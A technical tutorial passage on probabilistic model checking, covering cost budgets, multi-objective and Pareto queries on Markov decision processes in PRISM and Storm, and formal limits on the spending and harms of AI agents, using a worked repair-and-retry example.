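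Unfolding also works with several budgets, using one counter for each. With two budgets b1 and b2, a model with n states can grow to n × (b1 + 2) × (b2 + 2) states, up to 117 in this small example. *Multi-cost Bounded Tradeoff Analysis in MDP* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2020) extends the level-by-level method to several budgets. A level is now a pair such as (11, 1), the cost and the reviews still available. After a failed careful attempt and a repair the agent is at (4, 0), and after a failed quick one at (7, 1). No step increases either number, so the program can solve each pair after all the other pairs that its steps can lead to.

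The method also accepts lower limits. In one example, a Mars rover must collect scientific value of at least 100 and return to its base within 175 units of time, using at most 100 units of energy. A single visit to the base must meet all the limits. Otherwise, the rover could meet the time limit by returning early with nothing, then meet the value limit on a later visit, after the time had run out.

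Both methods were implemented in Storm, and each run was given two hours. In the runs that finished, unfolding took up to 36 GB of memory and the new method up to 5 GB. Unfolding was sometimes faster for small budgets, because it builds only the states reachable from the start, while the new method solves each level in full. Small numerical errors can add up from level to level, so guaranteeing a given precision at the end requires solving each level more precisely, by a factor equal to the sum of b + 1 over all the limits b. For the limits of 11 and 1, that factor is 12 + 2 = 14.

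So far, this section has considered the probability of meeting every limit in the same run. A different question is whether a single policy can meet each limit with its own probability, for example keeping the cost within 11 with probability 0.9 and the number of reviews within 1 with probability 0.8. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (2014) studies requirements of this form. It also unfolds the model, which turns the budgets into ordinary conditions on states and leaves a multi-objective query, the subject of the next section.

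### What each tool accepts

Storm takes the budget inside the path formula, with the name of the reward structure in braces:

```
Pmax=? [ F{"cost"}<=8 "done" ]
```

It needs no counter in the model and returns 0.9 for the running example. The 2026 tutorial by Volk and colleagues uses this form to plot a curve for a board game, with one query per budget. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) already lists cost-bounded properties among those Storm supports. Storm's source code also contains a quantile formula, in which variables replace the budgets.

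In PRISM, a model needs a counter like `purse` to track a budget. To find a quantile, the user can leave B unspecified and have PRISM compute the query for a range of values. In *Advances in Symbolic Probabilistic Model Checking with PRISM* (2016), Klein, Baier and colleagues wrote that the standard version had no algorithm for cost-bounded probabilities. They built an extended version that computes them directly, along with quantiles and queries with several budgets.

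| Tool | Budget probability | Least budget for a given probability |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | with a counter in the model | by repeating the query for a range of budgets |
| Extended PRISM of Klein and colleagues | built in | built in |
| Storm | built in, also for several budgets | quantile formula in the source code |
| mcsta | built in, returns all budgets up to b | read off the list of results |
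| MRMC | built in, for Markov chains only | by repeating the query |

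## Several limits at once

In the running example, "quick" has the lower expected cost, and "careful" needs fewer repairs. An operator may want to limit both, for instance because each repair keeps an engineer busy. A second reward structure counts the repairs:

```
rewards "repairs"
  [fix] true : 1;
endrewards
```

An agent that always chooses "quick" costs 5 and needs 1 repair on average. One that always chooses "careful" costs 5.75 and needs 0.25 repairs. Suppose the operator allows an expected cost of 5.3 and an expected 0.7 repairs. The obvious formula is a conjunction:

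```
R{"cost"}<=5.3 [ F "done" ]  &  R{"repairs"}<=0.7 [ F "done" ]
```

It is false because on an MDP each bound must hold under every policy, and "careful" breaks the cost limit while "quick" breaks the repair limit. This is the right result if someone else makes the choices. An operator who makes the choices needs to know whether a single policy meets both limits, and the separate minima are not enough to determine this. The lowest expected cost is 5 and the lowest expected number of repairs is 0.25, so limits of 5.3 and 0.5 can each be met separately, but no policy meets both.

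A multi-objective query covers all the bounds with one policy. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, distinguish three kinds, which look like this in PRISM:

```
achievability:  multi(R{"cost"}<=5.3 [ C ], R{"repairs"}<=0.7 [ C ])
numerical:      multi(R{"repairs"}min=? [ C ], R{"cost"}<=5.3 [ C ])
Pareto:         multi(R{"cost"}min=? [ C ], R{"repairs"}min=? [ C ])
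```

The achievability query is true if some policy meets both bounds, as one does here. The numerical query returns 0.7, the fewest expected repairs possible under the cost cap. The Pareto query returns the pairs of values where no policy can lower one without raising the other. Here they form the straight line from (5, 1) to (5.75, 0.25).

Inside `multi`, PRISM supports only transition rewards and uses the total reward `C` instead of `F`. In the running example this makes no difference, since every policy finishes with probability 1. With the free "wait" action, however, the idle agent again has the lowest total, 0, so the query needs a bound on success as well:

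```
multi(R{"cost"}min=? [ C ], P>=0.9 [ F "done" ])
```

The answer is 4.5. One policy that attains it waits forever in one run out of ten and always chooses "quick" in the others.

For totals without a deadline, Forejt and colleagues also require the reward bounds in a query to be either all upper bounds or all lower bounds. A query therefore cannot combine a cap on total cost with a minimum total benefit, but it can combine the cap with a minimum probability of success.

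### Counting how often the agent takes each action

The method goes back to a 2007 conference paper, which Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) expanded in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. They studied several events at once, each with its own required probability, and reduced the problem to a linear program whose unknowns are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action. Forejt, Kwiatkowska, Norman, Parker and Qu extended the approach to expected totals in 2011.

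For the running example, let `quick`, `careful` and `fix` stand for these expected numbers:

```
quick + careful = 1 + fix
fix             = 0.5 * quick + 0.2 * careful
cost            = quick + 4 * careful + 3 * fix
```

The first line holds because the agent makes one attempt at the start and another after every repair. Solving for the repairs and the cost gives

```
fix  = 1 - 0.6 * careful
cost = 5 + 0.6 * careful
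```

The expected cost and the expected number of repairs therefore add up to 6 under every policy, so no policy can keep the cost within 5.3 and the repairs within 0.5. Under a cost cap of 5.3, `careful` can be at most 0.5, so the expected number of repairs is at least 0.7.

A solution of the linear program also yields a policy. At the cap, `quick` is 1.2 and `careful` is 0.5, so the agent chooses "careful" with probability 0.5/1.7, about 0.29, at each visit to "work". Etessami and colleagues prove that such memoryless randomised policies suffice when every objective is to reach some set of states. More complex events can also require memory. In one of their examples, the policy must have a positive probability of visiting one kind of state infinitely often and a positive probability of visiting another kind infinitely often, and only a policy with both memory and randomness succeeds.

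The linear program takes time polynomial in the size of the model, but computing the whole Pareto curve may take longer. Etessami and colleagues construct models with n states whose curve has at least n^(c log n) corners, for some constant c > 0. They also show that a program can approximate the curve to within a factor of 1 + ε in time polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε.

### Weighted sums

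The set of achievable combinations is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points. Quatmann and Katoen prove this with a coin. Given two policies, a third can toss a biased coin at the start and then follow one of the two for the rest of the run. Its expected values are the weighted averages of theirs. If the coin picks "careful" with probability 0.4, the results are:

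```
expected cost      0.6 * 5 + 0.4 * 5.75 = 5.3
expected repairs   0.6 * 1 + 0.4 * 0.25 = 0.7
```

Convexity allows a program to explore the set by solving problems with only one objective. Forejt and colleagues choose a weight for each objective, add up the weighted costs and find a policy that minimises the sum. The policy supplies one achievable point, and because its sum is minimal, no policy can lie on the cheaper side of the line through that point. In the running example, three rounds are enough:

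1. With all the weight on cost, the best policy is "quick", at (5, 1). No policy costs less than 5.
2. With all the weight on repairs, the best policy is "careful", at (5.75, 0.25). No policy needs fewer than 0.25 repairs. By convexity, every point on the line between the two policies is achievable. Only the triangle between that line and the point (5, 0.25) remains open.
3. Equal weights, which correspond to the slope of the line, give a minimum of 3. No policy lies below the line, so the triangle is empty.

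The achievability query for (5.3, 0.7) needs only the first two rounds, because the point lies on the line between them.

Each round is an ordinary value iteration, and few rounds are usually needed. On a consensus protocol with 61,017 states, Forejt and colleagues' program answered a numerical query in three rounds and 0.87 seconds, while linear programming took 144 seconds. On a version with 181,129 states, the program took 2.83 seconds and linear programming ran out of memory. Computing the Pareto curve for the largest model, a task scheduler with about 2.5 million states, took ten rounds but about an hour and a half. Value iteration also handles objectives with a deadline, which PRISM's linear-programming method does not support.

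### What the cap limits

The coin meets the cost cap only on average over its two outcomes. Once it lands on "careful", as it does in 40 per cent of runs, the expected cost is 5.75, which is above the cap. The expected cost in the other runs is 5, which brings the overall average down to 5.3. If the agent tosses the coin anew for every task, its average cost over many tasks approaches 5.3. If the operator tosses it once and installs the result in a whole fleet, the fleet's average cost stays above the cap, at 5.75, with probability 0.4, and is otherwise 5.

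The same two expected values can come from quite different behaviour:

| Policy | Expected cost | Expected repairs | Probability of finishing at a cost of at most 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| coin at the start, "careful" with probability 0.4 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 0.77 |
| "careful" with probability 0.29 at each attempt | 5.3 | 0.7 | 0.82 |
| "quick", then "careful", then always "quick" | 5.3 | 0.7 | 0.90 |

The last policy uses no randomness. An operator who cares about individual runs would prefer it, but the multi-objective query does not distinguish between the three policies. To separate them, the operator can add a budget probability as another objective on the unfolded model.

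Memory cannot always replace randomness. Under a cost cap of 5.5, an agent that flips a coin to pick "careful" with probability 2/3 needs only 0.5 repairs. A deterministic agent costs at most 5.375 if it begins with "quick" and at least 5.6 if it begins with "careful", so the best deterministic policy under the cap costs 5.375 and needs 0.625 repairs. In an example by Etessami and colleagues, the agent makes a single choice among three actions, so it has no history to use and can reach the points between the corners only by randomizing. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) cites work by Delgrange and colleagues on queries restricted to deterministic policies with finite memory, for designers who do not want chance in the agent's decisions.

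### Constrained MDPs

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from trial runs, has the same problem, called a constrained MDP. It has one quantity to optimise and limits on the expected values of others, so solving it amounts to answering a numerical query. The optimal policy may again need to randomise. Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which Forejt and colleagues cite, covers the theory.

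A common way to handle such a limit is to minimise a weighted sum in which the limited quantity has an adjustable weight. In the running example, the sum is the number of repairs plus the weight times the cost. "Careful" is best at any weight below 1, "quick" is best at any weight above 1, and all policies tie at exactly 1. No weight therefore singles out a policy with a cost of 5.3 and 0.7 repairs. A learner that raises the weight whenever the agent exceeds the cap and lowers it otherwise can swing between "quick" and "careful". Its average over training may meet the cap even if its final policy does not.

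Constrained MDPs often discount later costs, as the formulation in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) does, whereas the queries above use undiscounted totals, so a cap means something different in each setting. With a discount factor of 0.9, "quick" costs 3.95 and "careful" costs 5.42. Under a discounted cap of 5.3, the agent could use the coin to pick "careful" with probability 0.92, and its undiscounted total cost would average 5.69.

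### Averages combined with totals

Finite expenses don't affect a long-run average, so a limit on the average can't control them, while a limit on the total is useless for a system that runs forever. Quatmann and Katoen's procedure accepts both kinds of limit in one query. In the earlier example of an operator who can scrap a faulty agent for 1,000 and install another, always scrapping lowers the long-run average from 1.31 to 1.25 per step, with expected fees of 111. If the operator limits expected fees to 50, the best policy scraps faulty agents in a randomly chosen 45 per cent of runs, and the average is 1.28.

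To compute this, the program again weights the objectives. It finds each region where the system can remain forever without adding to the total, computes the best weighted average there, and treats that average as a one-off cost incurred when the system settles in the region. Costs incurred along the way are added to the same sum, so the result is an ordinary total-cost problem. In experiments with a prototype in Storm, this approach was faster than MultiGain, an extension of PRISM that uses linear programming for long-run averages.

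For problems with several long-run average objectives, Luo and Pappas (2026) show in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that each corner of the Pareto front corresponds to a deterministic policy, and that the policies at neighbouring corners differ in their choice at exactly one state. Mixing the two policies gives the points between those corners.

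A random choice at the start has a more lasting effect here than in a task that ends. The factory with three machines makes 88.9 units a day with machine 1, at a maintenance cost of 0.11 a day. Quatmann and Katoen calculate that it makes 107.1 with machine 2, at a cost of 0.29. Choosing machine 2 with a probability of about one third gives an expected output of 95 units a day at an expected cost of 0.17. But the factory then stays with the chosen machine, so its long-run average is either 88.9 or 107.1 units a day, not 95.

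### Sampling policies instead of solving the model

All these methods store the whole model. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, avoid this by simulating runs. They represent each policy by a 32-bit number. In every state, the simulator hashes this number together with the state to pick an action, so the memory needed for a policy doesn't grow with the model. The program tries many random policies, estimates their values for all objectives from the same runs, and computes a confidence interval for each value. The least favourable ends of these intervals, and the points between them, give combinations that are achievable with a chosen level of confidence.

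In finite time the method can only show that a combination is achievable. If it finds no policy that meets the limits, it may simply not have sampled the right one. The sampled set can also be far too small. D'Argenio and colleagues measure the error by the factor by which one would have to scale the sampled set to cover the true one, so a factor of 1 is perfect:

| Benchmark | States | Objectives | Exact method | Sampling | Factor |
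|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-sea treasure | 532,000 | 2 | 3.8 min | 2.4–22 s | 1.35–1.71 |
| Breakable bottles | 36,000 | 3 | 21 s | 7–15 s | 10–32 |
| Fruit tree | 317 | 6 | over 1 hour | 10 s–8.4 min | 1.00–1.42 |
| Racetrack with puddles | about 720 million | 2 | over 1 hour | 56–77 s | unknown |

The fruit tree shows that an exact method can fail even on a tiny model when there are many objectives. D'Argenio and colleagues consider only models in which no policy can stay in a loop forever. They note that current exact tools give inconsistent results on other models. A policy can stay in a loop forever in the running example with "wait", so the 4.5 above is worth checking by hand, which the equations make possible.

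### Expected cost given that an event occurs

A limit may apply only to some runs, such as those in which the agent finishes. In the model where one repair in a hundred breaks the agent permanently, the policy "quick" has an infinite expected cost up to "done", but its expected cost given that the agent finishes is 4.92.

For a chain, one can compute this value by multiplying each transition probability by the chance of finishing from the next state and dividing it by the chance of finishing from the current one. After this reweighting, the agent moves from "work" to "done" with probability 0.505 and to "repair" with probability 0.495, and it always returns from "repair" to "work". The ordinary expected-cost equation, x = 1 + 0.495 × (3 + x), then gives 4.92. Runs in which the agent breaks have an expected cost of 7.92, so a limit on finished runs leaves out runs that cost more on average.

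On an MDP, a policy can influence which runs meet the condition and so count toward the conditional cost. For example, the agent that waits forever after one failed attempt has an expected cost of only 1 given success. A limit on conditional cost therefore needs a second limit on the probability of the condition, which again makes the question multi-objective. Quatmann and Katoen note that others have combined conditional expectations with other objectives on MDPs.

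### When another player makes some of the choices

An MDP query treats all choices alike, as either under the operator's control or hostile. In a stochastic game, different players control different states. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, computes what one player can guarantee whatever the others do:

```
<<agent>> R{"cost"}min=? [ F "done" ]
```

Suppose a repair firm decides after each failure whether to charge 3 or 5. The agent minimises over its own actions, and the firm maximises over the price:

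```
x = min( 1 + 0.5*(r + x),  4 + 0.2*(r + x) ),   r = max(3, 5)
```

The firm charges 5, and the agent's best response is "careful", which costs 6.25 on average. Treating the firm as cooperative gives a minimum of 5, which the agent cannot guarantee. Treating the agent as hostile too gives a maximum of 7, more than a sensible agent has to pay on average.

When there are several limits, the agent needs one policy that meets them all against every behaviour of the opponent. Quatmann and Katoen report that, for long-run averages, PRISM-games uses a form of value iteration that computes a convex set of achievable combinations of values for each state instead of a single number.

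## Which limits on a whole trajectory can be stated

People usually first state limits on an AI system in ordinary language, such as "never spend more than 100" or "do not cancel a booking without looking it up first". The table gives formulas for seven kinds of limit on a whole trajectory. In these formulas, `spent`, `recent`, `credit` and `bad` are records that the modeller adds to the state. On an MDP, each formula must hold under every policy.

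| Limit | Formula | Addition to the model |
|---|---|---|
| expected total at most c | `R<=c [ F "done" ]` or `R<=c [ C<=n ]` | none |
| chance of exceeding c at most p | `P<=p [ F spent>c ]` | a ledger with c + 2 values |
| no run ever exceeds c | `P>=1 [ G spent<=c ]` | the same ledger |
| at most k units in any w steps | `P>=1 [ G recent<=k ]` | the costs of up to w recent steps |
| long-run average at most a | `R<=a [ S ]`, or `LRA` in Storm | none |
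| cost never above twice the benefit so far | `P>=1 [ G credit>=0 ]` | a counter with no upper limit |
| no harm from a forbidden order or combination | `P>=1 [ G !bad ]` | a flag for each relevant event |

An agent that never finishes its task can satisfy the formula for the chance of exceeding c, but not the formula for the budget probability.

### A hard cap

For "never more than 100", the modeller can use the `purse` module from the section on budgets, with B = 100. Its variable `spent` then stops at 101, the value for any overspending, so the model grows from three states to at most 3 × 102 = 306. The restarting agent can reach 304 of them, because its total is never 0 in "repair" or "done". The cap is now an ordinary safety property, a condition on states that must never fail:

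```
P>=1 [ G spent<=100 ]
```

Such a cap holds with probability 1 exactly when it holds on every run, because a run that breaks it does so after finitely many steps, and that finite beginning has positive probability. PRISM's FAQ uses the same construction to detect whether an action ever occurs. It adds a small module that changes state when the action happens. The module leaves the original model's timing and probabilities unchanged, so all other properties keep their values.

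In the restarting example the formula is false, and the total passes 100 after about 80 steps on average. It is false even for an agent that carries out a single task with "quick". That agent overspends only if its first 25 attempts all fail, which has a probability of about 3 in 100 million, but one such path is enough. The cap can hold only if something in the model stops the agent, for instance a ledger that blocks actions:

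```
module ledger
  spent : [0..101] init 0;

  [quick]   spent+4<=100 -> (spent'=spent+1);
  [careful] spent+7<=100 -> (spent'=spent+4);
  [fix]     true         -> (spent'=min(spent+3,101));
  [wait]    spent+4>100  -> true;
endmodule
```

The agent also needs the free action "wait" in "work" so that it can still act once the budget runs out. A quick attempt costs only 1, but the ledger allows it only if at least 4 remains, because a failure makes a repair costing 3 unavoidable. With the more obvious condition `spent+1<=100`, an agent with a total of 99 could try "quick", fail and end up at 103. Checking the formula reveals this mistake, so it is worth doing even for a system with a built-in spending limit.

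*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates purchasing agents and shows the same difference between acting before and after a cost arises. When a circuit breaker stopped all the agents once the observed loss reached the limit, the final loss was 1.03 times the limit with instant observation and 2.2 times with a delay of fifty ticks. A ledger that reserved each order's charge in advance kept the loss within the limit.

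The guards use only a few numbers, which can be found without unfolding. Having more money left never makes a state less safe, so each state has a minimum amount that suffices regardless of random outcomes. Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*, study systems that must never run out of a resource, such as battery power, and can refill it only in certain states. They show that an algorithm can find a suitable policy in polynomial time, even if the system must also visit a given set of states infinitely often with probability 1. Enforcing a hard cap can therefore take much less computation than enforcing a cap that the system may break with a small probability, for which the amount spent so far matters.

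### Nested formulas and past costs

R formulas can appear inside P formulas, and the following one looks like a way to limit cost at all times without a ledger:

```
P>=1 [ G R<=7 [ C<=4 ] ]
```

In the restarting example with "quick", the expected cost of the next four steps is 1 + 1.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 5 from "work", 3 + 1 + 1.5 + 1 = 6.5 from "repair" and 0 + 1 + 1.5 + 1 = 3.5 from "done". The limit of 7 therefore always holds, whatever the current state. Yet the expected total after 4,000 steps from "work" is 1,000 × 5 = 5,000.

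PRISM evaluates a property in a particular state, so the inner formula has one truth value in "work", whether the agent has accumulated a cost of 5 or 5,000 on the way there. The formula concerns only future cost, and its four-step horizon always starts from the agent's current state.

The formula doesn't limit the cost of single runs over four steps either. From "work", two failures in a row have probability 0.25 and cost 1 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 8. The formula does limit the expected rate of cost. Each successive block of four steps has an expected cost of at most 7 given everything that came before, so the expected total over 4,000 steps is at most 7,000. One can limit the mean total directly with `R<=c [ C<=4000 ]`, or limit the total of single runs with a ledger.

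### Limits over a window

A limit on any w consecutive steps requires the model to record individual costs, because each step forward drops the oldest one from the sum. A window of four steps contains four costs, but in the restarting example with "quick" the current state determines the latest one, so the modeller needs to record only the three before it. With the three possible costs 0, 1 and 3, this multiplies the state space by at most 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The formula then shows that no four consecutive steps of the restarting "quick" agent cost more than 8. For a window of 100 steps, the record has to distinguish about 10^15 histories of successes and failures.

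A rule that takes less computation divides time into fixed blocks and resets the running cost total at the start of each. For blocks of 100 steps with a cap of 150, tracking the step and the total multiplies the state space by 100 × 152 = 15,200. However, the agent can reach the cap at the end of one block and again at the start of the next, so a 100-step window across the boundary can cost up to 300. Halving the block cap to 75 keeps every such window within 150 but also rejects many harmless runs. Mohammadi's proposal uses budgets that refill at fixed intervals, with short intervals to limit bursts and longer ones to limit sustained campaigns.

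In research on games and MDPs, "window" means a different limit, one between a cap and a long-run average. Translated to costs, it requires that, starting from every step, the average cost fall to at most a within l steps. *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows* (2013) introduced it as a conservative approximation of the long-run average. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) distinguishes a fixed l from a variant in which each run only has to meet the limit for some finite l, and notes that both are stronger requirements than a limit on the ordinary long-run average.

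In the restarting example with "quick", this limit holds for a = 2 and l = 2, because a repair costs 3 and the attempt after it costs 1, which brings the average down to 2. Any n consecutive steps therefore cost at most 2n + 1. The long-run average is only 1.25, but no value of l works for a = 1.5, because a long enough series of failures eventually occurs and keeps the average near 2 while it lasts.

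To check the limit, a program needs to follow only one open window at a time, because when that window closes, every window that opened inside it has closed too. The average over a window stays above a while the window is open, so when it closes, the average from any later starting point within it to the closing step must be at most a. *Life is Random, Time is Not* (2019) uses this kind of record to reduce the problem on MDPs to a problem on a larger MDP. The larger MDP's state space grows with the length of the window and the size of the costs, whereas a full record of past costs grows exponentially with the length.

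### Cost never above twice the benefit so far

A limit on the long-run ratio of cost to benefit does not constrain the ratio at any particular moment. A stricter rule is that, throughout the run, the cost so far may never exceed twice the benefit so far. The agent has to incur some cost before it gains any benefit, so it also gets a starting allowance of 20. The model has to track only one number, the credit, which is 20 plus twice the benefit so far minus the cost so far.

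Suppose that each finished task has a benefit of 4.5 and that the agent always chooses "quick". A failed attempt with its repair reduces the credit by 4. A successful attempt reduces it by 1 and then adds 9 one step later, for a net gain of 8. In units of 4, the credit goes down by one level or up by two, with equal probability. If x is the probability of ever falling one level below the current one, then

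```
x = 0.5 + 0.5 * x^3      so   x = 0.618
```

since after a gain of two levels the credit has to fall by three. The allowance is five levels, so the agent breaks the rule at some point with probability 0.618^5, about 0.09. The long-run ratio is 5/4.5, or about 1.1, well below 2.

No finite model can represent this rule exactly. A run with a credit of 400 breaks the rule after 100 more failures and another attempt, but a run with a credit of 404 does not, so the two runs need different states. The same argument applies to every pair of credit levels, and there are infinitely many levels because the credit can grow without limit. *One-Counter Markov Decision Processes* (2009) treats such a finite model with an unbounded counter as an MDP with infinitely many states.

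One equation is enough for the chain above, but the problem is much harder when there are choices. Piribauer and Baier's *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) considers whether the best probability of never running out of credit exceeds a given number p. An algorithm that always answers this would also solve the Positivity problem, which asks whether a sequence in which each term is a fixed combination of earlier ones, like the Fibonacci sequence, ever becomes negative. Whether any algorithm can solve that problem has been open for many decades, according to *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, July 2026). The Skolem problem, which asks whether such a sequence contains a zero, reduces to Positivity and was still open in November 2026, according to *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic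 Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026).

The difficulty is in comparing the optimal probability of running out with an exact threshold. Piribauer and Baier cite algorithms that approximate this probability, and a polynomial-time test for whether some policy runs out with probability 1. With several such counters and a probability requirement for each, the exact problem is undecidable.

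In practice, the problem disappears if the run length is known. In 1,000 steps the credit cannot rise above 20 + 500 × 8 = 4,020, which makes about 12,000 states. Another option is to cap the credit and let any excess lapse. With a cap of 40, the model has 126 states, and every run that satisfies this stricter rule also satisfies the original. However, with probability 1, an agent that runs forever will eventually have a series of ten failures, which uses up the maximum credit and breaks the stricter rule. The cap therefore suits only deployments of limited length.

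### Harm that does not add up

A reward structure adds costs, but some harms depend on the order of events. *Soteria* (2026), a system that checks the plans of language-model agents, gives the rule that an agent may cancel a reservation only if it has looked up that same reservation before. For one reservation, PRISM's "weak until" states this directly:

```
P>=1 [ !"cancelled" W "looked_up" ]
```

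The property is true if the agent never cancels a reservation before looking it up, even if the agent looks nothing up. The modeller adds a flag for each event. With ten reservations, the lookup flags alone have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. But a rule holds with probability 1 for all ten reservations exactly when it holds with probability 1 for each of them, so ten separate checks with one lookup flag each are enough.

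Combinations work in a similar way. Suppose that publishing a customer's postcode or date of birth alone is harmless, but that the two together identify the customer and do harm worth 100. With a flag for each disclosure, the cost falls on the step that completes the pair:

```
rewards "harm"
  [tell_postcode]  told_birth & !told_postcode : 100;
  [tell_birth]     told_postcode & !told_birth : 100;
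endrewards
```

Suppose that disclosing two items causes a harm of 100, but disclosing only one causes none. Charging 50 for each disclosure can then give the wrong expected harm. If a run discloses each item with probability 0.3, the expected total charge is 30. The true expected harm is 9 if the disclosures are independent, 30 if they always occur together and 0 if they never do.

Dependence between agents causes a different problem. In Mohammadi's example, fifty purchasing agents may each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company limits total exposure to $250,000 per trading day. If a price alert prompts all of them to buy, every order is within its own cap while the total is far above the company's limit. In 300 simulated runs, exposure averaged 2.4 times the limit. With a thousand agents, it reached 48 times the limit.

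The expected total does not depend on whether the agents' losses are correlated. Suppose each of the fifty agents buys once for $50,000 with probability 0.05. The expected total is $125,000 whether they decide independently or all follow the same signal, but the probability of spending more than $500,000 is about 0.00003 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. To capture the difference, the model must include the shared signal in its state and keep one ledger for the whole fleet. Mohammadi considers this dependence between losses the main open problem for a deployable system, because a ledger is only as accurate as the charges entered in it.

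### Any finite record can go into the state

Most of the limits so far could be stated by adding to the model, without extending the logic. A limit on a run depends on the past only through some record, such as a total or a list of flags. If the record has finitely many values and each step updates it by a fixed rule, it can be added to the model as a variable. The enlarged model is still a Markov model with the same probabilities, and the limit becomes a condition on its states or a cost on its transitions, which the ordinary operators can handle. *A Unifying Approach to Product Constructions for Quantitative Temporal Inference* (2024) shows that unfolding a cost budget is one instance of this general construction, which combines a system with a machine that tracks a requirement.

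Reinforcement learning uses the same idea. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a finite machine that changes state as events occur and determines which reward function applies. For example, it can reward an agent for delivering coffee only if the agent picked it up first and broke nothing on the way. This reward depends on the past, but it becomes an ordinary reward once the machine's state is part of the agent's state. The method has the same limit as the running ratio. The machine can only separate histories that finitely many regular expressions can tell apart, so it cannot count without an upper limit.

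Some results seem to contradict the argument. For each of three kinds of task, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives examples that no reward function on states and actions captures. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. They also show that a single reward cannot in general make an agent risk-averse, for instance so that it prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing.

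Both results keep the model's states fixed. If the state also records the cost spent so far, we can charge a step of cost c the amount f(spent + c) − f(spent), for any function f. These charges add up to f(total) − f(0) along the path, so their expected sum can penalise high totals more than proportionally. The state must record the full total unless f is simple beyond some point. Ranking by several rewards can also be handled with a multi-objective query, which keeps the rewards separate.

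Skalse and Abate's third kind of task does not concern the past at all. "You should always be able to return to the start" depends on what the agent could do, including actions it never takes. They show that rewards typically cannot express this either, but a formula on an MDP can:

```
filter(forall, Pmax=? [ F "start" ] >= 0.99)
```

The property requires that, from every reachable state, some policy returns to the start with probability at least 0.99. Replacing `Pmax=?` with the bound `P>=0.99` would require this of every policy, including those not designed to return. The logic can therefore express some limits that no reward can, and the bookkeeping argument isn't needed for them.

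### Too many states, missing numbers and rare disasters

The argument about finite records shows only that a model exists, and that model may be far too large to store. Tracking three budgets of 100 units each multiplies the state space by about a million, and tracking ten multiplies it by about 10^20. Hahn and Hartmanns avoid storing the unfolded model for a single budget, but the number of levels they compute still grows with the budget.

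Several methods reduce the computation needed to verify limits under every policy. Hard caps can be checked one at a time, so ten caps on the running example need ten models of at most 306 states each. For caps with a small tolerated probability, the tolerance can be divided among them, since the chance of breaking at least one cap is at most the sum of the separate chances. This is safe but may reject acceptable systems. Rounding every cost up to a coarser unit also errs on the safe side. A limit of $250,000 in units of $1,000 has 252 levels, but frequent small payments are then overcounted. Fifty identical agents with three states each have about 7 × 10^23 joint states, but 1,326 are enough if only the number of agents in each state matters. These methods help less in the search for a good policy, because its decisions may depend on all the ledgers together.

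A harm is harder to limit when nobody has assigned it a number. Rules about the order of events need only flags that record what has happened, and an uncertain cost can be entered at its upper estimate, since raising a cost never lowers a total. Mohammadi's design charges any effect it cannot classify at the highest rate among the matching classes, and keeps money, data loss and legal exposure separate when they have no common unit. But someone still has to identify the events and write the rule correctly. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, report a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A formula cannot limit a harm that the model's variables do not represent.

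The last objection is that a limit on an average permits rare disasters. This is true of every R formula, but the logic offers alternatives. One is to limit the expected excess over a budget, which takes the size of a loss into account. With the unguarded `purse` in the model, the reward structure is:

```
rewards "excess"
  [quick]   true : (spent>B ? 1 : max(0, spent+1-B));
  [careful] true : (spent>B ? 4 : max(0, spent+4-B));
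  [fix]     true : (spent>B ? 3 : max(0, spent+3-B));
endrewards
```

For a single task with "quick" and B = 8, the expected excess is 1.25. The probability of exceeding 8 is exactly 0.25, so the average cost of the worst quarter of runs is 8 + 1.25/0.25 = 13, compared with a mean of 5 over all runs. With a budget of 50, the steady agent from the second section has an expected excess of 0 and the erratic agent has one of 4.5. If the erratic agent's rare loss rises from 500 to 50,000, its expected excess rises to 499.5, but its probability of exceeding the budget remains 0.01.

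Conditional value-at-risk is the average over the worst share of runs. Piribauer and Baier note that, with non-negative costs, a program can optimise it on an MDP in exponential time. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a related measure to language-model agents. Its system keeps the cost so far in the agent's state, samples possible outcomes of the next action, and compares a weighted average of the worst ones with the remaining budget. Because this test covers only the next step, it can fail in the same way as the guard `spent+1<=100`, which ignores the repair that a failed attempt makes unavoidable.

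A second option is to turn the total budget into a limit for each step. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps and replaces any action that would cost more than this share. In four simulated driving environments, the method reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. If every step stays within its share, the total cannot exceed the budget, but this assumes that an action within the share is always available. With a budget of 100 for 50 steps, the running example starts with a share of 2. After a failed quick attempt, the share is 99/49, or about 2.02, but the only possible action is a repair that costs 3.

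If a disaster can happen by chance at any step, no policy can satisfy a formula requiring that it never happens. The strongest possible requirement is a bound on its probability over a stated period. With the failure probability of 0.0001 per step from the first section, the probability of at least one failure reaches about 0.63 over 10,000 steps.

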